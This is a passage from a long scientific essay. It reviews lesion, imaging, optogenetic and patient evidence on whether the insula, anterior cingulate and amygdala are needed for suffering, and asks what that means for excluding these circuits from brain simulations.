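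In *Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex* (1997), Pierre Rainville and colleagues tried to change how unpleasant pain felt to healthy people while keeping everything else constant. The volunteers, who all responded well to hypnosis, each put their left hand in neutral (35 °C) or painfully hot (47 °C) water, temperatures given in the team's *Cerebral mechanisms of hypnotic induction and suggestion* (1999). Under hypnosis, they heard suggestions that the hot water would feel more unpleasant, or less. They rated intensity and unpleasantness separately, and a PET scanner measured blood flow in their brains using a radioactive tracer.

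The suggestions changed ratings of unpleasantness but not of intensity. The hot water raised blood flow in the anterior cingulate more after suggestions of high unpleasantness than after suggestions of low unpleasantness, while the primary somatosensory cortex showed no significant difference. Rainville's *Brain Imaging Studies of the Hypnotic Modulation of Pain Sensation* (1998) reports that blood flow in the cingulate followed the unpleasantness ratings even after the team statistically controlled for differences between people and in intensity. The insula responded to the painful heat equally under both suggestions, so this experiment gives no reason to put it on the list.

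In *Cortical representation of the sensory dimension of pain*, Hofbauer and colleagues at the same laboratory used hypnosis to change the intensity of pain rather than its unpleasantness, and activity changed mainly in the primary somatosensory cortex. They called the two results a double dissociation, meaning that each manipulation affected one region but not the other. This is good evidence of two partly separate systems, because a general effect of hypnosis on the brain would not produce opposite patterns.

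The results don't fully separate intensity from unpleasantness. Suggestions about intensity also changed unpleasantness, as expected, because a weaker burn is usually less unpleasant. If the cingulate tracks unpleasantness, its activity should have changed in this experiment too. Rainville reports a smaller effect there that was not statistically significant. The study may have had too few people to detect it, or the cingulate may respond to something narrower than unpleasantness, such as the effort of reinterpreting a sensation.

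If the affective route served only pain, premise 2 would still lack support for dread and grief. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) lists scanning studies that point to a wider role. The front of the insula and part of the cingulate become active when people are excluded by others, dwell on a recent break-up or mourn a relative. Some researchers have concluded that these regions produce the hurt in all these cases. But scans alone can't show whether the activity contributes to the hurt. Testing that requires interfering with the activity.

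### Silencing pain cells in the mouse amygdala

Researchers can interfere with these circuits more easily in mice. In *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*, Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues (2019) studied the basolateral amygdala, a part of the amygdala that helps attach good or bad value to events. To find the right cells, they first used miniature microscopes mounted on the heads of nine mice to record about 3,400 neurons while applying hot water, cold liquid or a pin to a hind paw. Each painful stimulus activated between 13% and 15% of the active cells, and the three groups overlapped. Together they made up 24% of active cells, which the team named the nociceptive ensemble. Many of these cells also responded to bitter tastes, loud noise or puffs of air in the face, but about 6% of all the cells responded only to painful stimuli.

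The team then silenced the ensemble in other mice. They used a genetic technique to make the cells that were active during pin pricks produce an artificial receptor, so that a drug given later would quiet only those cells. With the cells quiet, the mice still noticed the pin and jerked the paw away, but they spent less time attending to the paw afterwards and tried to escape less often. The same was true for heat and cold.

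In another test, mice spent an hour on a track that was painfully cold at one end and painfully hot at the other. Six untreated mice soon learned to keep to the middle. Seven mice with the ensemble silenced entered the painful zones more often and stayed there longer.

Nerve damage can make even a light touch painful, and the ensemble seems to contribute to this. Its response to light touch grew by about 290% after a nerve injury but shrank by 38% in uninjured mice. Silencing the ensemble in injured mice did not make the injured paw less reactive. But these mice seemed to have little preference between a cold floor and a neutral one, whereas injured mice normally show a clear preference for the neutral floor.

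This is probably the best single experiment in favour of premise 2. It separates the reflex from the reaction to pain, its result holds for several kinds of pain, and it identifies particular cells. The experiment shows that the pin lost much of its functional valence, since it no longer drove the usual protective behaviour. It is reasonable to infer that the mouse also felt less bad, but the experiment doesn't show this directly, because a mouse cannot rate unpleasantness.

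Two of the findings give less support to the exclusion rule. Silencing the ensemble had no effect on anxiety, measured by how far mice ventured onto the exposed arms of a raised maze. Mice can evidently still be anxious when their pain is no longer unpleasant, so the cells that matter for pain do not matter for every bad state. Corder and colleagues also say that the ensemble cannot account for the whole experience of pain. They suggest that it adds a "pain tag" to the signal and passes this on to other regions, which would make it one step in a longer process.

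The evidence from humans that the amygdala contributes to the unpleasantness of pain is weak. Corder and colleagues cite reports of patients with amygdala damage who could detect painful stimuli but did not find them unpleasant. One of those reports concerns Henry Molaison (HM), an amnesic patient from whom surgeons had removed much of both temporal lobes. HM felt unusually little pain from heat, but Feinstein and colleagues note that nerve damage in his limbs may have been the reason.

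### Turning the cingulate up and down

Researchers have destroyed, stimulated and silenced the cingulate, usually measuring the effect with a test called conditioned place aversion. An animal receives something painful in one of two chambers and can later move freely between them. If it then avoids the chamber where the pain happened, the pain was presumably unpleasant enough to avoid.

Juarez-Salinas, Braz and colleagues (2019), in *GABAergic cell transplants in the anterior cingulate cortex reduce neuropathic pain aversiveness*, used a toxin to destroy the front of the anterior cingulate in mice and then injected formalin, an irritant, into a paw. Seven intact mice afterwards spent an average of 103 seconds less in the formalin chamber than before, while five mice with the lesion spent 16 seconds more. Rats behaved similarly in *Anterior cingulate cortex is crucial for contra- but not ipsi-lateral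 electro-acupuncture*. Rats given a sham operation cut their time in the painful chamber from 305 seconds to 184, while rats with cingulate lesions went from 316 to 365, not a significant change.

The lesions did not slow the mice in pulling a paw away from heat or change how long they licked the injected paw. The two laboratories interpret such behaviour differently. Juarez-Salinas and colleagues treat licking as a sensory measure, so they conclude that the mice still felt the sensory side of the pain. Corder and colleagues treat attention to the paw as a sign of unpleasantness. If they are right, the mice with cingulate lesions still found the formalin unpleasant, at least while it hurt.

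Zhang, Manders and colleagues (2017), in *Chronic pain induces generalized enhancement of aversion*, shifted the unpleasantness of pain in both directions. They gave cingulate cells in rats one of two light-sensitive proteins, so that light from an optical fibre would switch the cells on or off, depending on the protein. A laser warmed the rat's hind paw in each of two chambers, but the fibre's light was on in only one. The chamber the rats later chose showed how the light had changed the unpleasantness.

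| Laser on the paw | Cingulate cells switched on | Cingulate cells switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No effect | No effect |
| Mildly painful | More avoidance | Less avoidance |
| Strongly painful | No clear effect | Less avoidance |

Switching the cells on did not change how quickly the rats withdrew the paw, although only five rats took that test. Switching them off removed the rats' preference for harmless warmth over mild pain. This also happened in rats with a chronically inflamed paw on the other side, which had become more averse to mild pain than healthy rats. *Pain Inhibition by Optogenetic Activation of Specific Anterior Cingulate Cortical Neurons* (Gu, Uhelski and colleagues, 2015) had already reported that stimulating the cells that inhibit the rest of the region reduced pain behaviour in mice.

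Zhang and colleagues also found that a computer could tell strong pain from mild pain with 76% accuracy using only the firing of cingulate cells, when guessing would give 50%. This complicates the two-route picture, in which the sensory route handles intensity. But stronger pain is usually more unpleasant, so the cingulate might be representing unpleasantness instead, and this experiment cannot separate intensity from unpleasantness.

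The cingulate also does not matter for every painful event. In *Roles of the anterior cingulate cortex and medial thalamus*, cingulate lesions did not impair rats' long-term avoidance of a place where they had received electric shocks. The paper cites another study in which such lesions blocked avoidance after formalin but not after shock. The laser pulses in Zhang and colleagues' study lasted at most a few seconds, which counts against the suggestion that the region handles lasting pain rather than brief pain.

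The anterior cingulate cortex seems able to worsen or ease pain, depending on which of its inputs is active. *Newly Discovered Microcircuitry Between the Thalamus and Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Sutherland, 2019) reports a study by Karuna Meda and colleagues of two of these inputs in mice with nerve pain. When the researchers stimulated the input from the thalamus, the mice avoided the place where it happened, as though the pain had got worse. When they stimulated the input from the basolateral amygdala, the mice preferred the place, as though the pain had eased. Silencing one type of cingulate cell also made things worse for mice in pain. If a simulation could feel anything, switching off the wrong cingulate cells might therefore increase its distress.

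Juarez-Salinas and colleagues transplanted young inhibitory cells into the cingulate of mice with nerve pain caused by a chemotherapy drug. Before treatment, such mice prefer a chamber where they have received a painkiller, which suggests that they are in constant pain. The transplants removed this preference, although the mice's paws stayed oversensitive. But when the new cells spread from the front of the cingulate into the back, the relief disappeared. This also complicates the rule of excluding the whole cingulate, because adding inhibition to a larger part of it did less good.

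In January 2026, Oswell and colleagues, with Corder as a senior author, published a study in *Nature* on chronic pain and the cingulate cortex in mice. Penn Medicine's *Gene therapy ‘switch’ may offer non-addictive pain relief* (2026) describes how the team studied the way morphine eases suffering by imaging cells that track pain, and used software to read the animals' pain from their natural behaviour. They then designed a gene therapy that imitates morphine's effect on those circuits. It gave lasting relief without dulling normal sensation or activating the reward pathways that make opioids addictive. Morphine patients often say that they still feel the pain but it no longer bothers them, and this result suggests how a drug could have that effect.

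### People who had the operation

Surgeons have been damaging the anterior cingulate in people since 1948, at first to treat psychiatric illness and later to treat pain that nothing else relieved. In a modern cingulotomy, the surgeon drills small holes in the skull, guides an electrode into the anterior cingulate on both sides and heats the tip to about 80 °C for about a minute, which kills a small volume of tissue.

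In *The cingulum* (2024), Kollenburg, Arnts and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of cingulotomy. They counted patients as responders if their pain scores or use of painkillers fell by at least 30%, or if the original study called the result good or excellent. The response rate was 59% within three months, 49% between three and six months, and 77% after a year or more. The last figure is probably higher because of which studies followed patients for that long, not because patients kept improving. An earlier review by Sharim and Pouratian, summarised in *Cingulotomy for Intractable Pain*, found significant relief in 149 of 224 patients.

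The patients' descriptions matter more for premise 2 than the success rates. Some said that they still had the pain but that it did not worry them, or was not particularly bothersome. The two-route picture predicts this, because the surgery damaged the affective route and left the sensory route intact.

Other explanations also fit. Most of the early studies had no proper comparison group, and brain surgery is likely to have a strong placebo effect. Chronic pain often comes with depression and anxiety, which cingulotomy can relieve independently of any effect on pain. Cohen and colleagues' *Emotional and Personality Changes Following Cingulotomy* (2001) compared surgical patients with patients who had similar pain but no operation, and reported that the surgical patients became less tense and less angry. Calmer people may suffer less from the same pain, or they may just complain less. Kollenburg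 and colleagues mention another theory, that patients are easier to distract after surgery and can no longer keep their minds on the pain.

Controlled tests of pain should help settle the question, but according to Feinstein and colleagues, only two studies have done them, each with a single patient. Both patients rated painful heat or cold as more intense and more unpleasant after the operation. *Quantitative somatic sensory testing and functional imaging* (Greenspan, Coghill and colleagues, 2008) tested a patient before and after the surgery, which was done to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder. The other patient had schizoaffective disorder and had also undergone a second kind of brain surgery, so the cause of the change is uncertain.

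Results from two psychiatric patients cannot outweigh those from hundreds of pain patients, but the two sets of results may not conflict. Laboratory heat hurts for a few seconds, while cancer pain goes on for months, and much of its misery comes from thinking about what it means, whether it will get worse and when it will end. If cingulotomy interrupts that thinking, patients with cancer could suffer much less but still find a hot probe on the skin as unpleasant as before. The operation would then relieve an important form of suffering without showing that the immediate unpleasantness of a burn depends on the cingulate.

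### Patients who feel pain and do not mind

The clearest case appears to be pain asymbolia, in which patients report pain but do not seem to mind it. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six patients who developed it after damage to one side of the brain. All could recognise a painful stimulus anywhere on the body, but none pulled away as other people would, and some smiled during the tests. They also did not react normally to an examiner's threatening gestures.

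All six patients had damage to the insula. This fit an earlier suggestion by the neurologist Norman Geschwind that such damage could disconnect the somatosensory cortex from the emotional parts of the brain. The somatosensory cortex would still receive signals about the location and quality of a pain, but those signals would not reach the emotional areas.

In *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*, the philosopher Nikola Grahek built a theory of pain on cases like these. He argues that asymbolic patients feel pain without being in pain, because they have the sensation but not the part that makes it unpleasant and makes people act. On this view, ordinary pain is a compound of parts that usually occur together. Ploner's stroke patient, who had the unpleasantness with almost no sensation, would be the opposite case. Grahek's reading strongly supports the exclusion rule, because if the unpleasantness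 has its own circuits, a model without them might at worst have the sensation, which does no harm by itself.

Colin Klein, whose theory treats pain as a command to protect the body, thinks that Grahek has misdescribed the patients. They ignored threats as well as injuries. If they lacked only one component of pain, they should still flinch from a raised fist, because a raised fist doesn't hurt. Klein concludes that they have lost a general capacity to care about their bodies. On his view, their pain is normal and has no missing component, but it doesn't motivate them because they no longer care about what it commands them to protect.

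David Bain, the evaluativist, accepts part of each account. He agrees with Klein that the patients have stopped caring about their bodies, but argues that this changes the pain itself. If someone doesn't care about their body, nothing that happens to it seems bad to them, so on Bain's theory their pain is no longer unpleasant. This seems the better account of both facts, because it explains the patients' indifference to threats without claiming that the pain they smile through is as unpleasant as anyone else's.

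If Klein and Bain are right that people with asymbolia have lost concern for their bodies, the condition gives less support to the exclusion rule. The damage would have removed that concern, rather than a component of pain that modellers could leave out. People care about much besides their bodies, so someone indifferent to a pinprick might still be capable of loneliness or shame.

The medical evidence is also weaker than the philosophical literature built on it suggests. Feinstein and colleagues point out that Berthier's group examined the patients soon after their strokes, when the brain is often disturbed well beyond the damaged area. In many of the six patients, the damage extended past the insula, so insula damage may not have been the cause. Nobody has since reproduced the finding in other patients with insula damage, some of whom have become more sensitive to pain. Damage to the back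 of the insula and the tissue next to it can also cause severe, lasting pain.

### Turning pain down and making it impossible

The animal experiments are the strongest part of the case, and a small formula shows how far they go. Let *s* be the strength of the injury signal, *g* the amount by which the listed circuits amplify its badness, and *r* whatever badness the rest of the brain produces without them:

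unpleasantness = (*g* × *s*) + *r*

Silencing the amygdala ensemble or the cingulate lowers *g* and reduces the animal's aversion, which shows that *g* matters in an intact brain. But Premise 2 requires *r* to be zero, and not only for pain.

The place aversion results come closest to supporting the stronger claim, since mice with cingulate lesions showed no avoidance. These mice could have found the formalin just as unpleasant but been unable to learn where it had happened. The electric shock experiments partly address this possibility, because rats with similar lesions learned to avoid the place where they had received shocks. But that result also means that shock remained unpleasant enough to avoid without the cingulate, so *r* was not zero, at least for shock. The licking that survived in Juarez-Salinas and colleagues' mice may also be a sign that some unpleasantness remained.

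In Zhang and colleagues' table, the cingulate cells also seem more likely to amplify unpleasantness than to produce it. Switching them on made mild pain worse but had no effect on harmless warmth. If their activity were enough to produce unpleasantness, the rats should have disliked the light regardless of what the laser was doing. This isn't decisive, because light that activates many cells at once may not reproduce the pattern of activity in real pain.

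These animals also differ from a brain model in that their brains developed with all the regions present. Experimenters then removed or silenced one region and usually tested the animal within hours or days. A model without the listed circuits would never have had them, and if it could learn, other parts of it could take over some of their functions, which is the worry behind premise 3. Patients who have lived for years without these regions are a closer comparison. Very few have lost the insula, the cingulate and the amygdala on both sides, but Feinstein and colleagues tested one who had, a man known as Roger.

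## Evidence that suffering survives the loss of those circuits

Roger was 28 when a herpes virus infected his brain and destroyed most of the tissue that the exclusion rule covers. Using scans, Feinstein and colleagues found that he had lost 90% of the insula, 99% of the anterior cingulate cortex and all of the amygdala across both sides of the brain. He can form almost no new memories and can no longer smell or taste, but his intelligence, language and attention are normal, so he can understand and answer questions about pain. If premise 2 is right and suffering needs these regions, pain should bother him little or not at all.

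### Roger and the ice water

The researchers tested Roger when he was 55. On four days they held one of his hands, up to the wrist, in circulating water at 0 °C, testing each hand twice. Water this cold is very painful but does no harm over a few minutes. Before each cold test, they put the same hand in water at 33 °C as a control. A curtain hid the tanks, and nobody told Roger which temperature was coming.

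Throughout each test, Roger moved a slider to rate his pain continuously, rating its intensity on some days and its unpleasantness on others. The researchers explained the difference by comparing pain to a radio, which can be loud without being bothersome, and repeated the instructions every 30 seconds because of his amnesia. Roger seems to have grasped the distinction. He has diabetes, and in an interview he gave the finger prick for a blood test as an example of something painful that doesn't bother him, because he has to do it.

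In three of the four cold tests the slider reached the top of the scale, and in the other he pulled his hand out at 8.7 out of 10. In warm water the slider stayed at or near zero. His ratings of unpleasantness tended to peak sooner than his ratings of intensity, which is hard to explain if the virus had destroyed the part of his brain that makes pain unpleasant.

The researchers asked Roger to keep his hand in the cold water for as long as he could, and would have stopped each test after five minutes. He lasted 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for a group of 29 healthy men. Of those men, 59% lasted longer than Roger did in his longest test, which was 151 seconds. His times fell each day (151, 107, 54 and then 37 seconds), but four tests are too few to tell whether the decline means anything.

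Roger's facial expressions and bodily responses were consistent with his slider ratings. An expert in facial expressions scored silent video clips in random order, without knowing which water his hand was in. The expert saw signs of pain 36% of the time in the cold tests and none in the warm ones. When present, the signs had an average strength of 2.5 on a 16-point scale, almost exactly the figure for healthy men in a similar test. In cold water, the muscle that draws the eyebrows together was more active, and his heart rate and sweating rose. He also shouted more loudly and more often than healthy volunteers do, and on the third day he called out that he wanted his hand out.

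Any one of these measures could mislead. A face can grimace automatically, and a man who remembers pain might describe ice water in the usual words. But patients with pain asymbolia would have pushed the slider up for intensity but not for unpleasantness, whereas Roger pushed it up for both. His face, pulse and behaviour also changed as one would expect of someone in distress.

Feinstein and colleagues also suggest that Roger's pain was excessive. They propose that the missing regions normally help to regulate pain, so losing them left him less able to dampen it. The evidence that his pain was excessive is weaker than the evidence that it was intact. The comparison men averaged 29 years old, and Roger, whose illness left him talkative and uninhibited, might shout more than other people at the same level of pain. His facial expressions, the only measure that a blinded expert scored, were normal.

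Outside the laboratory, Roger shows little distress. His family describes him as always happy, and happier than before his illness, and he scored the minimum on a questionnaire about negative feelings. He does get angry, for example when a carer refuses him an apple because his blood sugar is high, but the anger passes within minutes. His lack of distress gives the exclusion rule some support, because the emotional half of the list is meant to prevent worry and sadness. But his amnesia may explain it just as well, since he can't brood over losses he doesn't remember, and other people with severe amnesia also tend to be untroubled by their condition. His brain damage also extends well beyond the listed regions, into the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus. His case is therefore strong evidence about pain, but not about grief or dread.

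### Other patients without an insula or an amygdala

Some neuroscientists have proposed that all human feeling arises in the insula. Damasio, Damasio and Tranel (2013), in *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula*, tested this idea on a patient who had lost the insula on both sides to the same kind of infection as Roger. They found every aspect of feeling intact, including bodily feelings and emotions. Mark Solms and Jaak Panksepp, in *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits*, reproduce an interview with what appears to be the same patient. When asked to suppose they had somebody else's mind, the patient asked when the transplant had taken place.

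Pain has also survived smaller injuries to the insula. *Roles of the insular cortex in the modulation of pain* (Starr and colleagues, 2009) describes two people with extensive insula damage on one side. When exposed to painful heat, both rated the pain as considerably more intense than healthy people of their age did. Brain scans showed no detectable activity in what remained of the insula, but unusually high activity in the primary somatosensory cortex on the damaged side. The researchers suggest that the insula helps adjust activity in other regions, so that what a person knows or expects can influence what they feel.

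The amygdala cases are more complicated, because losing the amygdala does seem to remove one kind of suffering. Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare inherited disorder, destroyed the amygdala on both sides of the brain in a woman known as SM. Snakes, spiders, horror films and haunted houses don't frighten her, and neither did being held up at knifepoint. *Altered experience of emotion following bilateral amygdala damage* (2007) describes interviews with SM by two clinical psychologists who knew nothing about her condition. Both thought she had a normal range of emotion, but they noticed how calmly she described traumatic events and how little sense of danger she seemed to have. One of them might have attributed this to resilience. The researchers, who knew about her brain damage, concluded that some of the deepest negative emotions were missing from her life.

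That conclusion needed revising six years later. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013) reports that SM and two other women with amygdala damage all panicked after a single deep breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide. The gas makes people feel that they are suffocating, and in some it sets off a panic attack lasting up to a minute. The women gasped, their hearts raced and they tried to tear off their masks. Afterwards they described the experience as completely new to them. The researchers had expected them not to panic, because earlier work by the team had found that the amygdala of mice detects carbon dioxide and triggers fear.

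All three patients with amygdala damage panicked, compared with only three of 12 healthy volunteers, which led the researchers to suggest that an intact amygdala may normally inhibit panic. The sample is small, but the result is suggestive. If amygdala damage made no difference, the chance that all three patients would be among the six people who panicked is 20 in 455, or about 4%.

Many of the healthy volunteers began to sweat and their hearts sped up just before they inhaled, but the three patients showed no fear in advance. So the amygdala seems necessary for dreading the mask but not for the terror of suffocation once the gas is in the lungs. A model without an amygdala might likewise not fear what it sees or hears, but still be able to feel distress caused by signals from inside the body. SM still had an insula and a cingulate cortex, though, and the University of Iowa names the insula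 as a possible source of the panic, along with the brainstem and the diencephalon, a region just above the brainstem.

### Pain activity without pain

The insula and the anterior cingulate are reliably active in brain scans of people in pain. Researchers call these regions, together with the thalamus and the somatosensory cortex, the "pain matrix". Some have wanted to use its activity to test new drugs, or to show in court that a person is in pain.

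In *The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals*, Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016) looked for this activity in two people who have never felt pain. Both carry mutations that disable a sodium channel in the body's nerves. Injury-sensing nerve cells need this channel to pass on their signals. Their sense of touch is normal. In a scanner, these two people and four healthy people of similar age each received 24 one-second pricks on the back of the right hand from a point 0.2 mm wide.

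The two people who felt no pain rated the sensation of the pricks at 4.6 out of 10, close to the 4.4 reported by the four healthy volunteers. The volunteers rated the pain at 3.2. The two pain-free people reported none, yet their pain matrix responded normally. With only six people, the study could have missed a moderate difference between the groups. The main result doesn't depend on that comparison, because the usual regions were clearly active in both pain-free people.

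The most likely explanation is that the pain matrix responds to anything that grabs attention, as pain usually does. *A Multisensory fMRI Investigation of Nociceptive-Preferential Cortical Regions and Responses* reports that sounds, flashes and ordinary touch can activate almost all of the matrix's cortical regions, although some researchers still believe that at least part of it is specific to pain. One good argument for their view comes from *The Role of the Insular Cortex in Pain*, which reports that electrical stimulation of the insula makes people feel pain, an effect that researchers have otherwise found only in the secondary somatosensory cortex.

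These findings can be reconciled. A scan averages the activity of many cells, and in the mouse amygdala, cells that respond only to pain sit among less selective ones. The human insula could contain a similar mixture. Stimulating it might then activate a wider pain network that can also run without the insula. *From the Pain Matrix to Functional Networks*, a review from June 2026, describes a general shift towards the view that pain depends on interactions among many regions rather than on a single centre.

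Roger feels pain without the listed regions, while the two pain-free volunteers showed activity in those regions but felt no pain. An overseer would therefore learn very little about whether a brain model was in pain by checking whether it had an insula or whether that insula was active.

### Feeling without a cortex

If Roger's pain doesn't depend on the regions he lost, it must depend on regions he still has. His somatosensory cortex is mostly intact, as are his thalamus and brainstem, through which nearly all signals of injury pass. Feinstein and colleagues tried to identify the regions involved by scanning his brain while he was in pain, but he moved too much for the scans to be usable.

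A minority of neuroscientists would look first at the upper brainstem, particularly two small structures. The parabrachial nucleus receives signals about the condition of the body, including injury, temperature and shortage of air. The periaqueductal grey, a sleeve of cells around a fluid-filled channel in the midbrain, helps organise responses such as freezing and fleeing. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (Solms, 2019) describes it as the place where all the brain's emotional circuits end.

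The modern version of this view comes from Merker's *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007). An animal has many needs and many possible targets but can do only one thing at a time. Merker argues that the upper brainstem combines information about where things are, what the animal needs and what it could do next, and that this makes experience possible. In his account, the cortex supplies increasingly elaborate contents, but the basic mechanism is much older than the cortex.

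In the 1940s and 1950s, Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper treated severe epilepsy by removing large pieces of cortex from patients who were awake under local anaesthetic, talking with them during the surgery. In about 750 operations, they never saw removing cortex interrupt a patient's consciousness. Stimulating the cortex accidentally set off nearly every kind of seizure, but it never produced the full electrical pattern of an absence seizure, in which a person goes blank for a few seconds and then carries on as before. Penfield and Jasper inferred that these lapses of consciousness begin deeper in the brain.

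Panksepp argued that mammals have inborn systems for fear, rage, attachment and play, that these systems lie below the cortex, and that stimulating them produces strong emotional reactions. Human patients with electrodes in such places describe what they feel. Solms adds an account of why animals feel. The body regulates blood pressure automatically, without anyone feeling it, but an animal has to compare its options when its needs are going unmet and it has no ready response. Solms thinks feeling is how the animal registers that things are getting worse or better.

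Solms also argues from brain damage. Very small injuries in or near the parabrachial nucleus can cause coma, whereas consciousness survives the loss of large parts of the cortex. This shows that the cortex depends on the brainstem, but the brainstem may only enable the cortex to feel. To show that the brainstem itself produces feeling, one would need signs of feeling in a creature with a brainstem and no cortex.

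Children with hydranencephaly are born with most of the cortex missing and fluid in its place, but the brainstem is usually present. In *Consciousness in congenitally decorticate children* (1999), Shewmon and colleagues examined four such children living in good conditions and judged all four to be conscious. Merker joined an internet group for parents and carers of children with the condition and read more than 26,000 messages over several years. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families and filmed four hours of the children's behaviour.

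The children, aged between ten months and five years, smiled and laughed when they were pleased, and fussed, arched their backs and cried to varying degrees when they were not. They responded differently to familiar people, and preferred particular toys, tunes and videos. Some had learned to make a noise by kicking trinkets that hung from a frame, and seemed to enjoy it. Several also had absence seizures. Parents could tell when a child had gone blank and when the child had recovered, which suggests that the children were normally aware.

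Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw* pointed out that doctors who accept Merker's view can't assume these children need no pain relief during invasive procedures. The philosopher Jonathan Birch draws on the same evidence in his proposal to treat a working brainstem as a warning sign in lab-grown brain tissue.

Most researchers remain unconvinced. One of the replies published with Merker's paper, *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?* (2007), accepts that the midbrain keeps people awake but argues that experience needs the cortex and thalamus. Another, *Consciousness is more than wakefulness* (2007), objects that nothing the children do seems to require reflective consciousness. That is true, but it doesn't rule out suffering, since a baby can suffer pain without reflecting on it.

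The evidence itself also has problems. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* notes that a scan of one of these children shows a remnant of the frontal lobe, so "without a cortex" is an exaggeration. Parents who have cared for a severely disabled child for years have strong reasons to see each smile as a sign of awareness, and Merker's own observations were not scored blind, unlike Roger's facial expressions. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, which regards the subcortical view as overreaching, describes the main evidence from the children and from rats without a cortex as evidence of motor behaviour, and crying and back-arching could be reflexes that occur without any feeling.

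Adults with massive damage to the cortex on both sides pose a further difficulty, because they are usually left in a vegetative state, awake but with no sign of awareness. Merker replies that the damage also disrupts brainstem circuits that normally receive signals from the cortex. If so, a brainstem that grew up with a cortex may be unable to function without one, even though a brainstem that never had one learns to. According to *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, the brainstem view is a minority one, and most researchers think that the upper brainstem enables consciousness without producing it, but the evidence doesn't rule out that it is enough for some kinds of experience.

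Even a modest chance that the brainstem view is right is a problem for the exclusion rule. The rule bars nociceptive pathways, so it would cover the parabrachial cells that carry signals of injury. It doesn't clearly cover neighbouring cells that signal thirst or lack of air, or the parts of the periaqueductal grey that don't handle pain. A model could therefore comply with the rule and still contain much of what Merker, Panksepp and Solms regard as the source of feeling.

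### Spared tissue and twenty-seven years of rewiring

A claim that suffering *needs* certain brain regions allows no exceptions, so one well-measured exception refutes it. The simplest defense of premise 2, that Roger is only one man, is therefore weaker than the same objection would be against a drug trial. His case can't show how common such exceptions are or rule out that his brain was unusual before the infection, but several other patients provide similar evidence.

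A more serious reply is that a small part of his insula, less than a tenth of the whole, survives at the front on the left. Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012), in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula, Anterior Cingulate*, found that this part is cut off from the rest of his brain in both wiring and activity, so it is unlikely to be doing much. They also found that his self-awareness is largely intact. This matters because, on Metzinger's account, pain is suffering only if it belongs to a self that the sufferer is aware of.

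The strip of cortex just above the left cingulate, which survives in Roger, is harder to dismiss. Feinstein and colleagues acknowledge that it overlaps with an area often active in pain scans. They also mention akinetic mutism, in which patients hardly move or speak and often seem completely indifferent to pain. The damage in these patients typically covers both the anterior cingulate and the supplementary motor area next to it. Perhaps the unpleasantness of pain depends on this larger territory, and Roger kept just enough of it. But patients with akinetic mutism may be in pain without showing it. If unpleasantness does depend on the larger territory, the exclusion rule's boundary is in the wrong place, because part of that territory is a motor region, which the rule allows.

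The most important reply is that Roger's brain had 27 years to adapt. Brains can reorganise extensively. Solms cites children who lost the whole left hemisphere early in life and whose right hemisphere took over its functions. He also cites animals whose auditory cortex came to process vision after experimenters rerouted the optic nerve to it. Feinstein and colleagues think something like this probably happened in Roger. They suggest that the brain may rewire itself to preserve pain because pain is so useful for survival.

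They add that even if other tissue can take over the unpleasantness of pain, the original regions were not necessary for it. By contrast, people who lose the early visual cortex don't recover normal sight however long they wait. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish what Roger would have felt if someone had tested him in the first week.

The timing of the other cases fits the rewiring explanation fairly well. Berthier's asymbolia patients had only recently had their strokes, and in mice, silencing reduces aversion within minutes. Roger and SM, who had lived with their injuries for decades, could still feel pain or panic. But the effects of a recent stroke are hard to interpret. Silencing the insula, cingulate and amygdala together in an otherwise healthy animal, then measuring how much it minds being hurt, would tell us more than another case like Roger's, but nobody has done this.

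Brain models also differ in whether they can rewire. If a modeller copies the connections of an adult brain, fixes their strengths and deletes the listed circuits, the model can't adapt. For as long as it runs, it resembles a patient in the first minute after the injury. If the model can change its own connections, it may come to resemble Roger. A network that learned from the start without data from those regions is closer to the children with hydranencephaly, whose brains never had a cortex to rely on.

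### Necessary, normally necessary or only a brake

The claim that suffering needs the listed circuits can therefore mean at least two things. A rival view holds that the circuits mainly regulate suffering that arises elsewhere. These views have different consequences for a model built without the circuits.

If every brain needs these circuits to suffer, a model without them can't suffer, whether or not it learns, and the exclusion rule does what its supporters want. Roger's case comes very close to refuting the claim that suffering from pain requires the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala. It doesn't refute the claim for the whole list, which includes nociceptive pathways, because his still work. A defender could say that a model without those pathways would have no pain to be bothered by. But then the ban on nociceptive pathways would be enough to prevent pain, and the other three bans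 would need some other justification. Working nociceptive pathways also aren't necessary for suffering in general, since nobody supposes that the two people who have never felt pain are incapable of grief.

The weaker claim is that a *normal adult* brain needs the circuits to suffer, at least until it has time to reorganise. Roger's case is compatible with this, and the experiments on mice support it, although they mostly show reduced aversion rather than none. If the claim is true, the rule protects a frozen copy of an adult brain but gives no lasting guarantee for a model that learns. It would then make sense to pair the rule with a limit on learning, or to repeat any welfare checks as the model changes.

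On the regulation view, the circuits adjust suffering that arises elsewhere. Roger's low pain tolerance fits this view, as do the higher pain ratings of Starr's two patients, the panic of all three women without an amygdala, and the two people who rated heat or cold as more unpleasant after surgeons had damaged the cingulate. Solms notes that animals without a cortex are also excessively emotional. *Top-down descending modulation of dorsal spinal excitatory transmission from the insular cortex* describes a physical route for such regulation, in which signals run from the insula, one of the listed regions, to the spinal cord, where they can alter an injury signal before it reaches the brain.

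The mainstream view has not moved this far. *Pain Perception and Modulation*, a review from 2025, still reports that damage to the anterior cingulate reduces the emotional side of pain and spares the sensory side. The animal experiments bear that out, so a theory in which the circuits only ever restrain pain can't be right either. They may do both, amplifying the badness of an injury while also holding down the distress that other parts of the brain produce. A small addition to the earlier formula shows what would follow:

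unpleasantness = (*g* × *s*) + *r* ÷ (1 + *b*)

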